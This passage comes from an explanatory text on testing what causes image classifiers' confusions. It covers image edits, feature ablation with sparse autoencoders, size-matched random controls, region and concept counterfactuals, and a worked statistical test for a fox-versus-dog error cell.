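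Researchers can test whether a feature causes a confusion by editing the picture, changing an activation inside the network, or transferring part of one picture to another. Such an intervention helps because it changes one of two things that otherwise always occur together. It can also reveal that a feature present during an error works against that error, as the pointed muzzle of the fox on the lawn did by favouring "fox".

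### Pasting and blurring

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, edited images to test guesses about what separates similar classes. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged similar activations close together on a map, divided the map into squares, and generated an image for each square that would produce its average activations. They also estimated how strongly each square supports each class.

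Researchers comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" found one square on the shark side that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan shifted the network towards "wok", but less strongly.

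The team tried ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of that class. The patches produced the intended wrong label in about two photographs out of five, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size. Since a patch might work only by covering up the whale, they also compared each one with a patch of random noise.

These results show that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale can make the network label it a shark. They don't explain why the network labels other whales as sharks, since those photographs are unlikely to contain baseballs. To explain existing errors, one has to start with the misclassified pictures and remove the suspected cue, as in the test with recoloured leaves.

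A sound test also needs comparison edits, like those in Sharma's (2026) *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma studied a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's late activations, which form a 7 × 7 grid over the picture. He chose eight features that responded mostly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 patches where each feature was most active. He then blurred each patch, or the 3 × 3 block around it, and for comparison applied the same blur at a random place in the same picture.

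| Average over eight features | Chosen patch | Random patch | Chosen 3 × 3 area | Random 3 × 3 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the true class's score | 0.48 | 0.08 | 4.50 | 1.07 |
| Drop in the margin | 0.62 | 0.11 | 4.91 | 1.11 |
| Labels changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Blurring the larger area changed 54% of labels for a feature that responds to the housings under the wings, but only 4% for a feature that responds to the landing gear of Boeing 737s.

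The chosen areas clearly matter more than random ones. But a random area may contain mostly sky, so the comparison doesn't show that the landing gear matters more than another part of the aircraft. A 3 × 3 area also covers up to 18% of the picture, far more than most of these parts do. A stricter test would be to blur an equally large and detailed area elsewhere on the aircraft.

### Changing an activation

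Sharma also removed the features inside the network. He reconstructed the activations with the autoencoder, set one feature to zero, and let the remaining layers compute the class scores. Because reconstruction loses some information, he measured each drop against a run in which he reconstructed the activations without removing any features.

Removing a feature at its most active position lowered the margin by 0.007 on average. A small effect is expected because the network averages over all 49 positions before it computes the scores. Removing the feature everywhere lowered the margin by 0.113. No label changed in either case. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several features and positions. By contrast, zeroing one feature often corrected an error in Wong and colleagues' refitted network, where each class used only a few dozen features.

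Removing a random feature barely changed the scores, but this was again an easy comparison, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any given picture.

For studying confusions, the margin between the true class and its strongest competitor is more useful than the true class's score alone. Removing the cabin-window feature everywhere lowered the true class's score by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, so the competitor's score must have fallen by about 0.058. The windows support both classes, so removing them does little to separate the two.

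Removing a feature that two classes share can also affect them very differently. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), a "tower" feature was active in pictures of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, and Flovik suggests that the network can recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. Weakening the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which he takes as a sign that the network uses towers as evidence against chain saws. But his method weakens the decision layer's weights for every unit that contributes to the tower feature. This also weakens other features that use those units, which could explain the effect on chain saws too.

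Even a clear effect on the label doesn't show what the feature responds to. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that two features can be active in the same parts of nearly the same pictures, even though one responds to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. The researchers strengthen or weaken a feature and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture, so people can see what changed.

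In one test of the rebuilt pictures, an AI model predicted which of two new pictures would activate a feature more. Adding the rebuilt pictures to examples of high and low activation raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% on one collection of bird pictures. On ImageNet, with the same image network, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Rebuilt pictures seem to help most when the differences between classes are small, though the gain is small even then.

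### Would any change of that size do?

Removing part of a network's activations may do damage simply because it disturbs the later layers. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how much of the damage comes from this. They replaced the output of one component of an image network with its average over 256 pictures. For comparison, they shuffled the change caused by this replacement among the channels and added the shuffled change to the original output instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the component computed.

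Removing one component of the smallest MambaVision network lowered its accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, and the 90% confidence interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, another image network, removing a component lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect a difference when there is one.

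A developer who had tested MambaVision's components without the shuffled changes might have concluded that each had a specific function that added a third of a point. The same mistake is possible with a single feature. If removing the lawn feature corrects 12% of the errors in a cell and a random change of equal size corrects 11%, the lawn probably has little to do with those errors.

### Swapping regions and concepts

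A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, looked for the smallest such change by copying regions from one picture to another. They start with a picture $I$ that the network assigns to one class and a picture $I'$ that it assigns to another. Each has a grid of activations, $f(I)$ and $f(I')$. The edited grid is

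$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

where $a$ is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others, and $P$ determines which cell of $I'$ goes where. Checking every combination would take too long, so the program tries all single replacements, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the second class, and repeats until the label changes. With a 7 × 7 grid, the first step compares 49 × 49 = 2,401 replacements.

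On photographs of 200 bird species, changing the label took an average of 7.4 cell replacements when the second species was random and 5.3 when it was similar to the first. The most effective cell to replace was usually the same across different pictures of the second species (78% agreement), but less often across different second species (42%). The important region therefore depends on the alternative class.

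The network labelled one red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. The label changed to red-winged blackbird when the program copied in a red wing spot from a picture of another blackbird. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network had erred because the spot was hard to see in the original. That is plausible, but a red spot might be such strong evidence that adding one would change the labels of real cowbirds too. Pasting it into pictures of cowbirds would test this. If their labels also changed, the swap would show that the network uses the spot as evidence for a red-winged blackbird, but not why it mislabelled this picture.

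Some of the swaps made little sense, such as replacing a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore required both regions to show the same part of the bird. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) applied swapping to misclassified pictures of birds and dogs. Its program finds the position that contributes most to the prediction, replaces the activations there with similar ones from 20 correctly classified pictures, and repeats this until the label is right, up to 100 times. The number of replacements matters because correcting an error by replacing most of the picture explains very little.

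Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, changed named concepts instead of regions. They collected pictures with and without each of 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow or blur, and trained a linear classifier to find a direction in the network's activations for each. For a misclassified picture $x$ with true class $y$, their method looks for amounts $w$ that minimise

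$$\text{CE}\big(y,\; t(b(x) + wC)\big) + \alpha|w|_1 + \beta|w|_2$$

where $b(x)$ is the list of activations, $C$ contains the concept directions and $t$ is the rest of the network. The first term rewards a correct label, and the other two keep the changes few and small. The method can't add a concept that is already in the picture or remove one that is absent. For a zebra that the network labelled as an African hunting dog, it might add stripes.

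Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with known faults. Each network learned five animal classes, one of which always appeared with the same cue, such as dogs in snow. They then ran the method on 50 pictures of that class that lacked the cue and that the network misclassified. The planted cue was among the method's top three concepts in 95% of cases on average. It was among the top three in 4% of cases when they ran the method on a network trained without the cue, and in 2% when they picked concepts at random.

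This is stronger evidence than a convincing example, because the researchers knew the answer. The main test favoured the method, though, because the cue was in every training picture of the class and on the list of concepts. When the researchers took the cue off the list, the method returned related concepts. A developer who forgot to include "lawn" might get "greenness" or "park".

More recent methods can change a concept in the picture itself. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator that lets users switch concepts on or off while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. On photographs of faces, its edits changed the classifier's label at least as often as those of earlier methods and distorted the pictures less.

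### Can a layer explain a confusion?

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, gives a "causal explanation" for each of the most frequent confusions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, the first layer causes the network to label deer as dogs because of their brown texture and horses as birds because of green backgrounds, while a later group of layers causes it to confuse cats with dogs.

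The layers come from a calculation on the network's 452 test errors. For each layer, Pasichnyk measured the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly small changes to the layer's weights would affect the loss. Three of the seven groups of layers had the largest gradients. But the published values combine all the errors, so they can't show that the first layer matters more for deer than for cats. The calculation also doesn't involve changing the images, such as by recolouring a deer or replacing the grass behind a horse.

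The paper includes one kind of intervention, in which Pasichnyk retrained only the three selected groups of layers. This corrected 55 errors and introduced 49 new ones. In an earlier version of the paper, he took this as evidence that the gradients identify the layers to repair. For the current version, he retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three groups. The selected set ranked 11th, with 7 fewer errors overall, while the best set had 18 fewer and the worst had 20 more. A random choice would do at least as well as the selected set 31% of the time, and he withdrew the claim.

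The current version still contains the causal explanations of individual confusions, but no test in it supports them. Retraining a layer couldn't have supported them even if the selected set had come first, because a layer contains many features, and retraining it can correct an error by strengthening evidence unrelated to the original mistake.

### A test for one cell

A developer who suspects that lawns make a network label foxes as dogs could test this as follows.

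1. Review the labels, and set aside pictures where the label is wrong or doubtful.
2. Divide the remaining errors in the cell at random into two halves, and use only the first half to choose a feature.
3. Remove the feature from the pictures in the second half, and record the scores of all classes.
4. Repeat this with many random features of equal strength.
5. Make the same change to correctly labelled foxes and dogs, and to misclassified foxes without a lawn.

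The second step guards against chance results. Suppose removing an irrelevant feature corrects any given error 5% of the time. Among 20 errors, it would correct one on average. But if the developer tries 100 such features independently, there is an 80% chance that removing at least one of them corrects four or more errors. Testing that feature on new pictures would usually show that the result was luck.

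"Equal strength" can mean two things, and both are worth checking. Making a shuffled change of the same size tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Removing another real feature that is equally active in the same pictures tests whether the network reacts this way to losing any feature it has detected.

Suppose the second half contains 100 errors, and the developer also tries removing the muzzle.

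| Feature removed | Now fox | Still dog | Now another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 46 | 44 | 10 |
| Muzzle | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| Random, equal strength (average) | 9 | 83 | 8 |

Removing the lawn corrects 37 more errors than removing a random feature. Removing the muzzle stops the classifier from answering "dog" for 44 pictures, but it doesn't answer "fox" for any of them. The muzzle supports both animals, so without it a third class gets the highest score, as happened when we removed the shared feature from the first of the three invented classifiers. If the developer counted only the pictures no longer classified as "dog", which number 56 for the lawn and 44 for the muzzle, both features would seem to cause the confusion.

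The scores also matter for the 44 pictures still labelled "dog" without the lawn. If dog led by 5.2 in one of them and now leads by 3.8, the lawn contributed to the error but wasn't enough to cause it alone.

Many cells are too small for this test. If a cell has six errors, each half has only three, which is too few to conclude much from. The developer would have to collect more pictures of foxes first.

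### What if the edited pictures look strange?

A network may change its answer because a blurred or painted area is unlike anything in its training pictures. Sharma mentions this as a limit of his own blurring test. Making the same kind of edit elsewhere in the picture helps as a comparison, because a blur on the sky is about as unnatural as a blur on the wing. It also helps to remove the lawn in several ways, such as replacing it with sand, snow or pavement. If the label changes to "fox" each time, the change is unlikely to be due to the strangeness of one particular edit.

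Image generators can make more natural edits, but they may also change other things. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) say that earlier methods spread their changes widely over the picture, and therefore allow changes only within a chosen region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests models that process both pictures and text. It instead checks each edit afterwards, requiring enough change inside the area marked for change and very little outside it.

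Using the classifier to guide the generator creates a further risk. *FiRe* (2026) explains that one influential method uses the classifier's own gradients to steer the edit towards another class. This is a good way to discover possible cues, but the edit will contain whatever changes the label, whether or not that involves the lawn. To test the lawn, the developer should specify the edit without using the classifier.

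Changes to activations have the same problem, since zero may be an unusual value for a feature. Kousar and Zia also replaced a component's output with its output for a different picture, so that the new values were ones the component does produce. For the foxes, one could use the lawn feature's value from a correctly labelled fox. That value may still be unusual in combination with the other features, so it makes sense to test changes to both the picture and the activations. If the results differ, as they did for the aircraft, the feature probably captures only part of what the edit to the picture removed.

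### What if another feature takes over?

If a network can recognise a lawn by either its colour or its texture, removing only one of them may change nothing, even though the lawn causes the error. Studies of language models have also found that when researchers remove one component, later ones may adjust and partly restore the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the test can therefore underestimate what the removed component did.

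Removing features one at a time can miss their combined effect, so the usual approach is to remove them in groups. Kousar and Zia found that removing all components of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Testing single components would have missed most of that effect. Shuffled changes to the same groups did much less damage, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

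However, the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), another study of language models, suggests a shorter search by removing the main components first and then checking which others have become important. For the fox, the developer would remove the colour feature and retest the others without it. Editing the picture avoids some of this work, because replacing the whole lawn removes its colour and texture together.

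### What if several changes correct the error?

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) looks for several edits that change a label, requiring each new edit to use a different part of the image. When it finds more than one, none of them can be the only explanation. A change can also correct an error without removing its cause. For example, the same change of bias corrected two classifiers that had failed for different reasons.

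Some corrections are still more informative than others, because different causes would have different effects on other pictures. If the lawn is responsible, removing it should help with foxes on lawns but not with misclassified foxes on sand. Adding a lawn behind correctly labelled foxes should also make the classifier label some of them as dogs, and more of them than adding an equally large patch of sand would. Lowering the bias term for "dog" would instead help with foxes on both backgrounds wherever the scores are close.

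Some errors have more than one cause. For example, the lawn and the unequal biases both caused the error on the original fox. To find out which matters more across the cell, the developer can make each change separately on the same pictures and compare how many foxes it corrects and how many dogs it makes the classifier mislabel as foxes.
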